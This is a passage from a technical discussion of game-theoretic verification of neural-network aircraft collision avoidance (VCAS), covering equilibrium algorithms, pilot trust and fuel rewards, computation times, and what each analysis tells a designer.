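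Working backwards from the last step and choosing the equilibrium with the highest total each time can lead to a total far below the optimum. In the group's example, the players can reach a situation with two equilibria, one that gives them 0 and 8 and another that gives them 5 and 2. The backward method chooses the first because its total is higher. But the first player, who would get nothing, then avoids the situation, and the resulting total can be arbitrarily low. Choosing the second equilibrium would have given them a total of 7. The group's algorithm therefore starts from any equilibrium, picks one history, and improves the choices along it while leaving the rest unchanged. The total never falls, but it may not reach the optimum.

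### Equilibria in the two-aircraft model

For VCAS[2], the program starts from a single state and lists everything that can happen from there. It only runs the networks on specific inputs, so it needs no pre-images or MILP, and the networks can be of any kind. But each result covers only one initial state rather than a four-foot band of them.

Yan and colleagues list the accelerations that each advisory permits, which confirms the pairing inferred earlier from the original model. They also let pilots choose zero acceleration at any time. In another version, each pilot has a level of trust in the system, from 1 to 4, which tends to rise after the pilot follows an advisory and fall otherwise. Only these changes in trust are random, not the aircraft's motion.

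In the first experiment, both pilots receive a reward equal to h, the intruder's relative altitude, at a chosen second. In the zero-sum version, the intruder's pilot receives −h instead. Yan and colleagues report that the equilibrium strategies reach a safe separation sooner.

For example, suppose the intruder starts 50 feet above the ownship, the gap widens by 10 feet per second, and every advisory is "clear of conflict". If the ownship accelerates downwards and the intruder upwards, the gap after k seconds is 50 + 10k + 3k² feet, which exceeds 100 after three seconds. If the intruder's pilot works against the ownship and also accelerates downwards, the accelerations cancel out, so the gap is 50 + 10k feet and takes six seconds to exceed 100.

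Because both pilots receive the same reward, the best equilibrium is the best flight they can produce together. In the earlier notation, finding it is like checking EX^k safe or ⟪own, int⟫X^k safe for that one start, not ⟪own⟫X^k safe. The reward also counts only separations with the intruder above as good, whereas "safe" includes the intruder being more than 100 feet below.

The second experiment adds trust and fuel consumption to the rewards. The table shows the results for the version with the most randomness. The pilots look ahead to the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

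| Seconds | States | Time to build the model (s) | Time for a Nash equilibrium (s) | Time for a correlated equilibrium (s) | Final separation (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 82 |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 123 |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 | 26.7 | 5.8 | 199 |

The number of states grows more than tenfold with each second, and building the model takes most of the computation time. Correlated equilibria are faster to compute here because they require solving only a linear program at each state.

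Over four seconds, the pilots ignored 20% of the advisories. Yan and colleagues connect this to saving fuel, but the way the reward is defined may be the cause. As printed, each pilot earns a positive reward for separation and trust while the separation is up to 200 feet, but only a fuel penalty beyond that. Pilots who could pass 200 feet would therefore earn more by stopping just short of it, which fits the final separation of 199 feet.

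The analyses make different assumptions about the intruder's pilot, so their answers can differ without contradicting each other.

| Analysis | Assumption about the intruder's pilot | Information the ownship's pilot can use | What a designer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X^k safe | may take any permitted action | the full state | whether the ownship can reach safety without the intruder's help |
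| Zero-sum game | tries to make the ownship fail | the full state | how much reward, or what probability of safety, the ownship can secure |
| Best equilibrium | follows the agreed strategy because deviating does not pay | the full state | what the pilots could achieve by coordinating |
| Game with beliefs | tries to make the ownship fail and sees everything | past percepts, private states and actions | what the ownship can secure with the information it has |

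If ⟪own⟫X^3 safe is false but an equilibrium reaches safety in three seconds, the designer should look for a way to coordinate the two aircraft. The equilibrium gives no protection if the intruder's pilot makes a mistake or lacks the equipment. The game with beliefs is the closest match for certifying the ownship alone, but Yan and colleagues tested it only on the pursuit and pedestrian examples, and the pursuit network is far smaller than those in VCAS[2].
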